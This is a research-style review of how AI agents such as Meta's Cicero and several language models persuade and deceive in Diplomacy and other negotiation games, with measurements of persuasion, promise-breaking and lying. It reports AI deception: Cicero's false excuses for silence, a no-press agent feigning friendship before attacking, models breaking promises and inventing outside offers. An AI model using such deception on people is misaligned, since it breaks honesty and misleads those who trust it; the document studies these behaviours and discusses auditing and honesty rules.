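Here τ(*a*) is the probability of orders *a* according to a model that imitates people, *Q*(*a*) is the player's expected result from those orders, and λ sets how much human habit counts. Suppose Italy promises to stay out of Marseilles, and people who write such a message keep their word 90% of the time. If breaking the promise would improve Italy's expected result by 0.1 and λ is 0.1, the chance of a breach rises from 10% to about 23%. If λ is 0.05, so that results count for more, it rises to about 45%. Cicero relied less on a promise when the sender would gain by breaking it, but it did not classify messages as true or false.

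In another example, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England, and its plan depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and withdrew its own fleet. When England replied that it could not trust France, Cicero expected an attack and struck first at Edinburgh. When England agreed only if France also left Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies where they were.

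Cicero then chose the orders with the best expected result, given these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that matched what it had said. The intent also included orders for the other player. For these, Cicero considered only orders that player was fairly likely to give and picked the ones that would help Cicero most. So it would ask Italy for support at Munich only if Italy could plausibly agree.

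Finally, Cicero filtered its draft messages. Sixteen classifiers were used to detect nonsense, and they caught 83% of it in a test on 362 examples. Another filter removed messages that did not fit the intent, and a third removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected result, for instance by warning a player it planned to attack. Before any filtering, experts judged 93% of the drafts consistent with Cicero's plan and 87% consistent with the board, compared with 76% and 62% for a language model trained without intents or the board position.

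Cicero's planning program controlled what it said about its own and the recipient's moves, which the Diplomacy taxonomies count as part of ethos. Its reasons and friendliness came mostly from imitating people. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that they had little control over when Cicero asked questions, revealed information or explained its actions. Cicero also considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not the relationship over the rest of the game.

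Cicero could persuade a player by explaining how its plan could work. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero, playing France, wanted Tunis and told Turkey to take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey called them "impossible targets". Cicero suggested a route for the Turkish fleet through the Ionian Sea, and Turkey conceded, "hm, you're right". The researchers chose this conversation as an example of success, so it doesn't show how often Cicero persuaded players this way.

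### Silence and false excuses

Cicero's messages described the moves it planned at the time, so it seldom lied about them. But it revised its plans after every message it sent or received, so by the deadline it might no longer intend to keep a promise it had made a few minutes earlier.

An honest agent can also struggle to find anything useful to say to a player it plans to attack. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. He said that every draft that was honest about the attack failed the filter for strategic value, so Cicero sent nothing. Cicero also sometimes stopped replying when an ally rejected its plan and proposed a worse one.

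If cooperating with the player was still useful to Cicero afterwards, it often opened the next turn with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from people who wrote such things after a silence. Players often accepted the excuse, at least the first time, and kept cooperating, even though Cicero had improved its position at their expense.

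The false message combines an apology with a justification, so an annotator could count it as both pathos and logos. The filters tested whether a message fitted the planned moves and would help Cicero, so a false account of last turn's silence could pass both tests. Zijlstra gives no count of these excuses, so the story does not show how much they contributed to Cicero's results.

Zijlstra also describes how Diplodocus, another Meta agent, persuaded without words in no-press Diplomacy. Playing Italy in one game, it moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which suggested that it had no further plans against Austria, and repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's Austrian units where they stood. The support had no tactical use, but it reassured Zijlstra, who began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed.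 Diplodocus immediately launched "a crippling attack".

### Forty games against people who did not know

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. The seven scores in a game appear to add up to 100%, so a typical player would average 14.3%. Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

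The website told its users that it had taken part in AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that an AI was in their game until the study was over. No in-game message suggested that anyone had noticed. After one game, a player wondered whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but the others did not pursue the idea. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short turns helped Cicero go unnoticed, because people in a hurry make mistakes similar to Cicero's.

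The league shows that Cicero could negotiate well enough to pass as a person and win, but not how much of its success came from negotiation rather than tactics.

### Measuring persuasion by changed orders

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tried to separate the two. The researchers ran 24 games of up to 14 turns, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The players were told that there was a bot in the game. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games. It would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good.

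Before each negotiation, people entered the orders they were planning to give, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans at the same point. A program then translated the messages into moves. If player *i* suggested a move to player *j*, the suggestion counted as persuasion when both of these conditions held:

- the move was not among *j*'s planned orders;
- the move was among *j*'s final orders.

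Suppose France plans to hold in Burgundy, Italy suggests an attack on Munich, and France then orders the attack. Italy has persuaded France, unless France had planned the attack all along. Comparing a player's orders with its earlier plans is a better test of persuasion than relying on Li and colleagues' examples of successful persuasion, which had no record of what the recipient planned beforehand.

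The researchers counted a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move and then did not order it. As in Peskov and colleagues' games, people also marked the lies they told and the ones they suspected.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Suggestions that changed the recipient's orders | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
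| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% | Not measured |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.57% | Not measured |

Both people and Cicero tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but people's attempts to persuade other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's did. Cicero sent many more messages, so it probably still changed more human orders in total, roughly 60 compared with 40 changed by people.

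Cicero's lower success rate may have had little to do with its wording. By the end of a game, people were good at telling which players were Cicero (an F1 of 0.81, up from 0.58 after the first turn). They suspected its messages twice as often as other people's, although it seems to have broken its word half as often as people did. They also lied to it more, in about 5% of the messages they sent it, compared with 2% of those they sent each other. People may have listened to each other more because they knew they were dealing with a person, or because they wanted to join forces against the bots.

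Cicero's design may also have lowered its score. It based its messages on moves that the recipient was already fairly likely to make, and a suggestion that matches the recipient's own plan can't count as persuasion under this measure. An agent that works this way could be a useful ally and still score low.

The measure misses other kinds of influence, such as talking a player into an alliance or out of an attack. It can also credit the wrong player, since France may have changed its orders because of something England wrote. The program was fairly accurate at detecting persuasion, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. For broken commitments its precision was only 0.51, so about half of the breaches it counted were not real. This makes the comparison between Cicero and people on broken commitments much less certain.

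In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players (Cicero). Only 14% agreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs, while 52% disagreed. But 29% said they had been able to make plans with the AIs, close to the 33% who said this of other players.

### Winning by tactics

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* attributes Cicero's victories to its tactics, based partly on a separate experiment of 180 games without human players. Seven copies of Cicero played each game, and only three of them could message one another. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary messages, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games.

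What the copies said to each other had no detectable effect on their results. The best of these conditions, messages about game actions only, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, being randomly assigned France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

This is good evidence that Cicero could play well without meaningful talk, but weaker evidence that talk didn't help it against people. All seven copies of Cicero used the same planning program, so they could predict each other fairly well without messages. People are less predictable, and Cicero might learn a good deal about France's plans from France's messages. The experiment also compared meaningful messages with random ones, so it did not directly measure the effect of silence.

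Talk matters more in some other games. In the conquest game that O'Neill and colleagues designed, tactics matter less, and language-model agents won 12.3% of games when they could not negotiate, compared with 22.2% when they could.

### A style profile with eight numbers

Cicero was built for Diplomacy, whereas Li and colleagues studied how general-purpose language models negotiate from a prompt alone. They sampled 1,000 negotiation phases from webDiplomacy, gave a model the role of one player, and had it write a single reply to the other player's last message. The prompt included the conversation, recent orders, and the location of every unit and supply centre. They instructed the model to get the other player to make moves that would benefit the model's own position, now or later.

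The researchers tested Llama 3.1 and its DeepSeek-R1 version ("distilled R1"), two of the small models they had also tried as judges, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Magistral. An LLM judge marked which of the eight tactics appeared in each reply and in the human messages from the same phases.

For each speaker *s* and phase *p*, the judge's answers form a list **f** of eight ones and zeros. Li and colleagues divided the list by the number of sentences, then averaged over all the phases *P* to get one profile for each model *k* (**m***ₖ*) and one for people (**h**):

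**m***ₖ* = (1 ÷ |*P*|) × Σ **f***ₖ,ₚ* ÷ sentences*ₖ,ₚ*

**h** = (1 ÷ |*P*|) × Σ **f**ₕᵤₘ,*ₚ* ÷ sentencesₕᵤₘ,*ₚ*

They compared the profiles in two ways. L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, here in eight dimensions. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the profiles, and so on the mix of tactics:

L2 distance = ‖**m***ₖ* − **h**‖ = √ Σ (*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*)²

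cosine distance = 1 − (**m***ₖ* · **h**) ÷ (‖**m***ₖ*‖ × ‖**h**‖)

An invented example with only two tactics shows the difference.

| Speaker | Game-Move | Rapport | L2 distance from people | Cosine distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Model A uses the two tactics, rapport and moves, in the same proportions as people but half as often, so only the L2 distance shows a difference. Model B favours rapport, while people favour moves, so both distances show a difference.

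Model A may have a lower rate only because it writes longer messages. The judge gives each tactic one yes or no for the whole reply, and the score is that answer (1 or 0) divided by the number of sentences. A two-sentence reply with one proposal scores 0.5 for Game-Move, while a four-sentence reply with a proposal in every sentence scores 0.25. A model can therefore get closer to people or further from them on L2 distance just by changing the length of its replies. Cosine distance is safer, as long as length lowers all eight scores in proportion.

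### Which models were closest to people

Magistral's persuasion was closest to people's and distilled R1's was furthest from it, particularly in talk about moves and shared information. Li and colleagues suggest that training focused on mathematics and coding left distilled R1 less able to imitate human negotiators. That can't be the whole explanation, because Magistral is also a reasoning model. Magistral has three times as many parameters as distilled R1, which may matter more.

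All three models fell short on personal thoughts and reassurance. Their published replies mostly sound businesslike, while people joke, complain and hedge. Distilled R1, for example, writes sentences such as "Let us continue to work together to secure more supply centers". One human player writes, "Just take Belgium and I'll help myself to the rest", with a smiley. Another offers a plan and immediately admits that it is "only to my benefit for this turn".

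The finding about reassurance is less certain than the general impression. Li and colleagues checked the judge against experts only on messages written by people, and even there personal thoughts were the hardest tactic to label. One of distilled R1's sample replies praises the alliance and ends, "I'm confident that with our combined efforts, we'll achieve our goals." In the published labels, it is marked as containing rapport and an apology but no reassurance, although it plainly reassures and apologises for nothing. Mistakes like this could explain some of the models' apparent shortage of reassurance.

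The distances also have no human baseline, because Li and colleagues do not report how much the profiles of two groups of people would differ. The models did not have to build a relationship either. Each took over a conversation from a person, wrote one reply and never saw the answer, so the test could not show whether a model would apologise after its own stab or repeat a reassurance that had failed.

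### Training models on human messages

Li and colleagues next tried to make the models negotiate more like successful human players. They selected 18,420 dialogue turns from phases in which players gained supply centres, and trained each model to reproduce the human reply to each message. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Each training run took about a day on four graphics processors.

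The cosine distance between the models' mix of tactics and people's fell by 2.2% for distilled R1, which started furthest from people, and by 0.7% for Magistral. These are probably percentage points, because Li and colleagues report the distances themselves as percentages, where 0 means the same mix of tactics and 100 means no tactics in common. The models' use of rapport, compliments and apologies moved closest to human levels, but they still had difficulty with personal thoughts and reassurance.

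The selected messages were not necessarily good ones, because players who were gaining centres may have done so through allies they already had. Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on randomly selected messages, so any shift towards the way people persuade might also have come from training on ordinary human messages.

A more human profile also does not guarantee sensible negotiation. Li and colleagues single out an improved reply from distilled R1 with explicit plans for Moscow and St Petersburg. The model promises to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg, but the spaces are too far apart for either move to be possible in one turn. The judge scores messages only on whether they are about a move, so an impossible promise scores as well as a useful one. A human ally would notice the mistake at once and might well stop listening.

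Li and colleagues did not have the trained models play the game, and they acknowledge that they measured no win rates. It is unknown whether matching human tactics more closely would help an agent win.

### Counting words instead of tactics

As a further check, Li and colleagues used word lists to count words for each mode in the same replies. They counted words about social ties, commitment and authority as ethos; words for causes, contrasts and quantities as logos; and words for feelings as pathos. The table gives the average rates before and after training.

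| Speaker | Ethos words | Logos words | Pathos words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.184 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.455, then 0.438 | 0.284, then 0.270 | 0.138, then 0.138 |
| Magistral | 0.505, then 0.513 | 0.181, then 0.176 | 0.154, then 0.156 |
| Distilled R1 | 0.630, then 0.642 | 0.179, then 0.185 | 0.205, then 0.206 |

The models used far more ethos vocabulary than people, and distilled R1 used the most, about twice as much as people. Ethos vocabulary is different from ethos in the eight tactics, since a reply can score high by using words like "alliance", "commitment" and "together" without saying where any army is going. Distilled R1 fits this pattern, as it also differed most from people in its talk about moves.

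Training hardly changed the models' vocabulary. The largest change was 0.12 standard deviations. Llama closed about an eighth of its gap with people in ethos words, and the other two models moved slightly further away. The caption says that values were "swapped" between the original and trained models, so there is some doubt about the direction of the changes, though not their size. The accompanying text agrees with the order shown here.

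### Later and larger models

Li and colleagues tested small models from 2024 and 2025. Researchers have since tested stronger ones but have not sorted their messages into ethos, logos and pathos. Duffy and colleagues had unmodified language models play full-press Diplomacy and found that the larger ones did best, though smaller ones still played adequately.

A model's skill at negotiating doesn't determine how much it lies. In *PieArena* (2026), a test of business negotiation, leading models reached the level of MBA students. The lie rates were about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but models from xAI had much lower rates, in single digits or the low teens. Developers' training choices may make a considerable difference.

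O'Neill and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with people. In their study, human players won about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. People accepted the first proposal in 56.3% of negotiations and otherwise made counter-offers or walked away. The six AI models were more agreeable, accepting the first proposal in 67.6% of negotiations on average, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted it in 79.8%.

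However, Gemini chose partners much as people did. People negotiated with an average of 1.94 of their three opponents and Gemini with 1.88, compared with 1.60 for the six models overall. People and Gemini were also more likely than the average model to attack someone they had been negotiating with.

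## Choosing and restricting the way an agent persuades

People who build an AI player can influence how it persuades by telling it to apologise or give reasons, or by training it on messages that do. Researchers can also use such instructions to test one kind of appeal against another, and the results so far depend heavily on the audience. A label such as logos or pathos does not show whether the agent is telling the truth, which is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict it.

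### Turkey and its six enemies

Duffy and colleagues set up a Diplomacy position in which all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy. They told the language model playing Turkey to improve these relationships during one turn's negotiation, using a method they specified. Three models played Turkey (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini), and each tried every method 20 times. Another model, Mistral-Small, played all six other powers.

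The listeners rated their relationship with Turkey as enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally. An attempt succeeded if a listener raised that rating from "enemy". The table adds the mode that seems to fit each method best.

| Method | Mode | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere apology | Pathos | Among the two largest |
| Lying | Any | Among the two largest |
| Appeal to empathy | Pathos | Little or none |
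| Appeal to fairness | Logos or pathos, depending on the wording | Little or none |
| Reason | Logos | Little or none |

Apologies and appeals to empathy both count as pathos, but apologizing was among the best methods and appealing to empathy barely worked. Advice to "use more pathos" would therefore not have told Turkey which tactic to choose. The results may differ because an apology admits a wrong and implies that Turkey will behave better, while an appeal to empathy asks a rival to care about Turkey's troubles. The difference could also be a quirk of Mistral-Small, and Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that other models may respond differently.

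A model told to lie could invent a plan, a reason or a feeling, so lying does not belong to any one mode, and the result does not show which kind of lie worked. Honest reasons may also have been hard to find in a position where everyone had already turned against Turkey, while a liar could offer whatever the listener wanted. Even so, lies succeeded only about 11% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini achieved no significant shift with any of the five methods.

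Duffy and colleagues measured attitudes rather than moves, so a listener could promote Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" and still attack it that turn. Another of their experiments suggests that good relations do not always bring gains. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 each played France against six copies of a weaker model, and scored points for surviving, holding centres and winning early. The other powers thought much better of o3 than of Kimi K2. o3 outscored Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points when players could talk (p = 0.79), and by 3.1 points when they could not (p = 0.021). Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

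### How much the listener decides

The Turkey experiment used one model for every listener, so it could not show how much the choice of listener matters. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) tested this with fifteen AI agents in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*. In each of 1,049 games, a "requester" had up to ten turns to persuade a "holder", who started with $100, to donate to a cause. The researchers told holders they could donate but should keep as much as possible. Every agent played both roles against every other agent.

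This design allowed Sadab and colleagues to separate the holder's effect from the requester's. Differences between holders accounted for 47% of the variation in the amounts given, and differences between requesters for 2%. Most of the rest was variation between games. Three holders hardly ever gave anything, and the researchers had trained two of the other agents to persuade, which made them unusually generous as holders. Without these extreme cases, the shares were 22% and 4%.

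The requester's skill still mattered despite its 2% share. DeepSeek-R1 raised an average of $31.90 per game, more than twice the $14.60 that Mistral-Nemo raised. But average losses ranged from nothing to $83.50 depending on the holder, so a requester would usually have gained more from facing an easier holder than from writing better messages.

Requesters chose their own appeals, but the rules barred threats and deception. They reported relying on gratitude and rapport in 35.5% of turns, emotional appeals in 17.1%, and explicit logical argument in only 0.6%. The tournament therefore provides almost no evidence on whether logical argument would have worked better.

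In half the games, Sadab and colleagues had the requester speak for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group in a humanitarian crisis. Requesters named a particular person in 80% of turns when speaking for an individual and 44% when speaking for a group, but holders gave nearly the same amounts, $19.80 and $22.02 on average. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, but only for this one change of wording.

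They also trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each role. One copy learned from requesters that had raised money and another from holders that had refused every request. The table shows how much of the $100 holders gave to requesters when the trained and untrained versions played each other.

| | Untrained holder | Holder trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | $90.60 | $0.00 |
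| Trained requester | $99.00 | $2.10 |

The untrained holder already gave away so much that a better requester had less than $10 left to gain, so the table cannot show which kind of training is more powerful in general. It does show that good appeals achieved very little against a holder that had learned to refuse.

Refusing was always the right choice for these holders because they got nothing in return for their money. But in Diplomacy, France would do badly if it rejected every offer, and Italy can offer something France wants. Sadab and colleagues accept that requesters might matter more if they could supply evidence or make enforceable commitments, or if nobody had told the holder to keep the money.

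Two listeners can also respond to the same cue in opposite ways. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to argue six models out of correct answers using repetition, logic, credibility and emotion. On average, Llama 3.2-3B withstood four rounds of persuasion in 3.5% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 71.7%. On general-knowledge questions, attributing the messages to someone in authority made Mistral 7B more resistant (from 8.9% to 27.4%) but Llama 3.3-70B less resistant (from 45.3% to 31.6%).

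Huang and colleagues made the listeners more resistant to persuasion by telling them to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". In the standard test this helped all six models, but by very different amounts. On a set of harder cases, GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60.1% to 95.0%, while Qwen 2.5-7B's rose only from 39.2% to 41.8%. A Diplomacy player, however, has no correct answer to maintain and should change its plans when another player makes a good offer.

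### People and models respond to different appeals

An agent that persuades other agents well may not persuade people as well. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared language models with people using replies from Change My View, the Reddit forum that Hidey and colleagues had studied. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the original poster's mind and one that had not. They then had eight language models play the poster and report whether each reply changed the poster's view.

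The models agreed with the real posters only slightly more often than chance (kappa between 0.08 and 0.18). GPT-5.1 labelled each reply for ethos, pathos and logos. Ethos meant credentials or experience, as it did for Hidey and colleagues, and did not include talk about plans.

| Modes in the reply | Share of replies | Changed the person's mind | Changed the models' minds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
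| Pathos only | 1.0% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Ethos only | 0.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Ethos and pathos | Under 1.5% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| All three | 15.2% | 57.1% | 65.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. The first conclusion rests on about 60 replies that used pathos alone. Those replies succeeded with people 41.7% of the time, which is below the 50% average that resulted from how the researchers chose the replies.

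The evidence on ethos is mixed. Models were easier to persuade than people when ethos was combined with other modes, but not when it was used alone, and only about a dozen replies used it alone. Replies that combine all three modes are also likely to be longer, and length was the strongest sign of success for both people and models. The rates in the table do not adjust for length.

The models' answers also changed with their role. When Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became harder to convince. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted many weak replies when it played the poster, but as an observer it mostly erred by rejecting strong ones. A designer who uses a model as a stand-in for human listeners could reach different conclusions about the same message just by changing the prompt.

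### What the labels are good for

Labels for tactics still help a designer describe an agent's style or check that it follows instructions. If the designer tells an agent to state its plan, give a reason and avoid flattery, counts of the Game-Move, Reasoning and Compliment labels show roughly whether it does. Li and colleagues go further and recommend their eight tactics as "measurement tools and optimization targets", although their own training brought models only slightly closer to people.

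Training a model to persuade in a certain way can also change behavior that the training labels don't cover. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive conversations in which the model always played the persuader. When the trained model later held the money, it gave away 83.5%, up from 12.4% before training. The conversations contained almost no refusals, which apparently made the model less likely to refuse. Human Diplomacy messages presumably contain plenty of refusals, which might prevent this, but Li and colleagues tested only the style of their trained models.

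An auditor could use the same labels to detect drift, a gradual or sudden change in how an agent behaves. The auditor would have each new version reply to the same set of positions and compare its profile of tactics with the previous version's. Some difference will appear by chance. Li and colleagues estimated this kind of uncertainty in their comparisons by resampling the negotiations 1,000 times, and an auditor could do the same before reporting drift.

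An auditor checking for drift between versions of an agent has to keep the positions and opponents the same, because the agent's style depends on them. Duffy and colleagues found that Qwen3's messages became more aggressive as a game went on, and that Kimi K2 was aggressive towards weak opponents but restrained towards strong ones. An auditor who compared one version's early games with another's late games, or changed the opponents, could mistake such differences for drift. Replacing the LLM judge could cause the same mistake.

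Auditors should also test how an agent responds to persuasion, since its own messages reveal little about this. Across Sadab and colleagues' fifteen agents, success as a requester was almost uncorrelated with success as a holder (0.14). Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the better requesters but gave away 30% of its money. A quick test would be to send an agent about twenty opening requests and count how many it refuses. In the tournament, this count ranked the holders nearly as well as a larger sample did, with a rank correlation of -0.74 between refusals and losses in other games.

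The labels are less useful to a player who receives a message. Jaidka and colleagues conclude that negotiation strategies alone cannot predict whether a recipient will trust a message, let alone whether the recipient should. A label can at most suggest what to check, such as the orders Italy gives after disclosing a plan. To warn France that an offer is probably a trap, a program needs to work out what Italy would gain by lying, as the detector in *Should I Trust You?* does.

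### Honesty needs a label of its own

The taxonomy cannot identify traps because honest and dishonest messages can use the same mode, and even the same words.

| Mode | Italy's message to France | Honest if | Deceptive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethos | "I'll support you into Munich" | Italy plans to order the support | Italy plans to attack Marseilles |
| Logos | "Germany can't defend Munich this turn" | Italy believes it | Germany has told Italy that Berlin will support Munich |
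| Pathos | "I'm sorry about last spring" | Italy regrets the attack | Italy wants time to prepare another |

Agents also invent reasons, though logos can sound like the most respectable of the three appeals. In bargaining tests, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models made up alternatives to the deal, such as a better offer from somebody else. OpenAI's o4-mini did this most. An annotator who saw only the message would label such a claim as reasoning.

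Duffy and colleagues measured reliability more directly by checking promises against orders. Four models each played eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and a second judged whether France's next orders kept them. The table shows the share of promises each model broke.

| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack, or to defend | To attack together | To support a unit |
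|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Nearly all of these promises would fall under Game-Move in Li and colleagues' taxonomy. The same label covers promises that Gemini kept nine times out of ten and ones that Mistral-Small broke three times out of four. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that require little of them and break those that limit their freedom.

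Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, because the game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders that the models in this study wrote. A failure to act also counted as a broken promise. The GPT-4o judges were not very consistent, with a kappa of 0.5 in a check on 50 messages.

Other classifications try to separate good persuasion from bad. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 articles on computational persuasion, describes a list of 40 techniques that distinguishes ethical from unethical ones, and a scheme that treats undesirable persuasion as the misuse of an ordinary rhetorical appeal. The second approach suits Diplomacy better because an annotator can record the appeal first and then judge whether the speaker is misusing it. But the game permits lying, so "deceptive" would be a more useful label there than "unethical".

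*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, the study of AI agents playing Among Us, applied two other sets of labels. The first came from speech act theory, which classifies utterances by what the speaker does with them. A directive is an attempt to get someone else to act, a commissive commits the speaker to an action, a representative states something as fact, and an expressive conveys a feeling. These labels would separate requests from announced plans, which Game-Move combines.

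The labels distinguished very little in Among Us, because 98% of the agents' utterances were directives. Hidden impostors made statements of fact slightly more often than crew members did (1.7% against 0.5%), which might be expected because impostors have to deny things. Gemini labelled every utterance three times, but gave the same label all three times for only 41% of them. Such low agreement is surprising if almost every utterance was a directive, so the 98% figure may be less certain than it looks.

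The second set of labels classified deception as falsification (saying something untrue), concealment (leaving something out) or equivocation (being misleadingly vague). Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive utterances, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and the rest were unusable. Agents equivocated more in games where more players were voted out, but no kind of deception was reliably associated with winning. Every agent ran on Llama 3.2, so the high rate of equivocation may be specific to that model.

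These labels come closer to what a listener wants to know, but a judge cannot assign them reliably from the message alone. Concealment is especially hard to detect because the hidden fact is not in the text, so 0.7% is probably an underestimate. Equivocation is easy to overcount because the reported categories have no place for a remark that is vague because the speaker does not know.

Auditors can label AI players' messages better because these players can record their plans. If an agent promises support while its logged plan is to attack, it has lied. If the promise matches the plan but not the final order, the agent has changed its mind, as Cicero often could after receiving another message. An auditor could record whether the agent lied or changed its mind next to the mode of persuasion and learn, for example, that its disclosed plans are accurate but its apologies are not. False excuses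 and insincere apologies would still be hard to identify, since a plan for the next turn does not show why an agent acted as it did on the last one.

### Whether agents should persuade like people

Developers have good reasons to make an agent's style more human. In *LLM Rationalis?*, 30% of people's strategies involved active listening and questions about the other side's needs, but every model used such strategies less than 5% of the time. A player that never asks what France wants will miss deals that would help both sides. An awkward style may also make people less willing to cooperate with an honest agent, as their suspicion of Cicero suggests. In bargaining competitions, warmth helped agents reach deals.

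Jaidka and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which a model trained on labelled Diplomacy messages is used maliciously to win someone's trust, as in phishing, where a fraudster tricks a person into handing over private data. They also propose using the taxonomy to design game characters with "dynamic deception tactics". Both uses require much the same abilities, but Diplomacy players expect lies, unlike people who answer a message about their bank account, who generally don't.

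A more human style also makes it harder to judge whom to trust. Friendly messages are evidence of goodwill only if some players who plan to attack don't bother to send them, and a model can easily send them to every player on every turn, including those it plans to attack.

Agents that imitate people also learn human dishonesty. Cicero seems to have learned its false excuses for silence from people. Li and colleagues trained on messages from players who were gaining centres, which would not exclude successful liars. Designers could instead keep only messages from players who then gave the orders they had promised. This would remove many false plans, though not false excuses or compliments.

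Pressure to persuade could make the problem worse. Bozdag and colleagues cite a study in which Claude models wrote more persuasive arguments when allowed to deceive. Instructions to deceive also helped agents win O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, but asking for more military support helped nearly as much. Designers may therefore be able to require honesty without making agents much less successful.

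Restricting modes of persuasion would be a poor way to insist on honesty. A ban on pathos would stop an agent from apologising for a real mistake but allow it to invent a reason for its next attack. A rule against false statements in any mode would be better, but an agent could get around it by being vague or leaving things out. Designers would also need to cover misleading omissions and decide how much an honest player may keep to itself. France can reasonably decline to tell Italy where its fleet is going. Disclosing the attack on Munich to distract Italy from an attack on Venice is harder to defend.

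Current rules on manipulation also depend more on honesty and harm than on the type of appeal. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban (2025) treat appeals to both emotion and reason as lawful persuasion if they are transparent and respect people's freedom to decide. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for its models' behaviour, an assistant must not steer users by manipulating them psychologically or concealing relevant facts. Losing a territory to a lie in a board game would hardly count as significant harm under the Act. The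 ban also concerns people's behaviour, so it does not seem to cover one agent deceiving another unless this misleads or harms a person.
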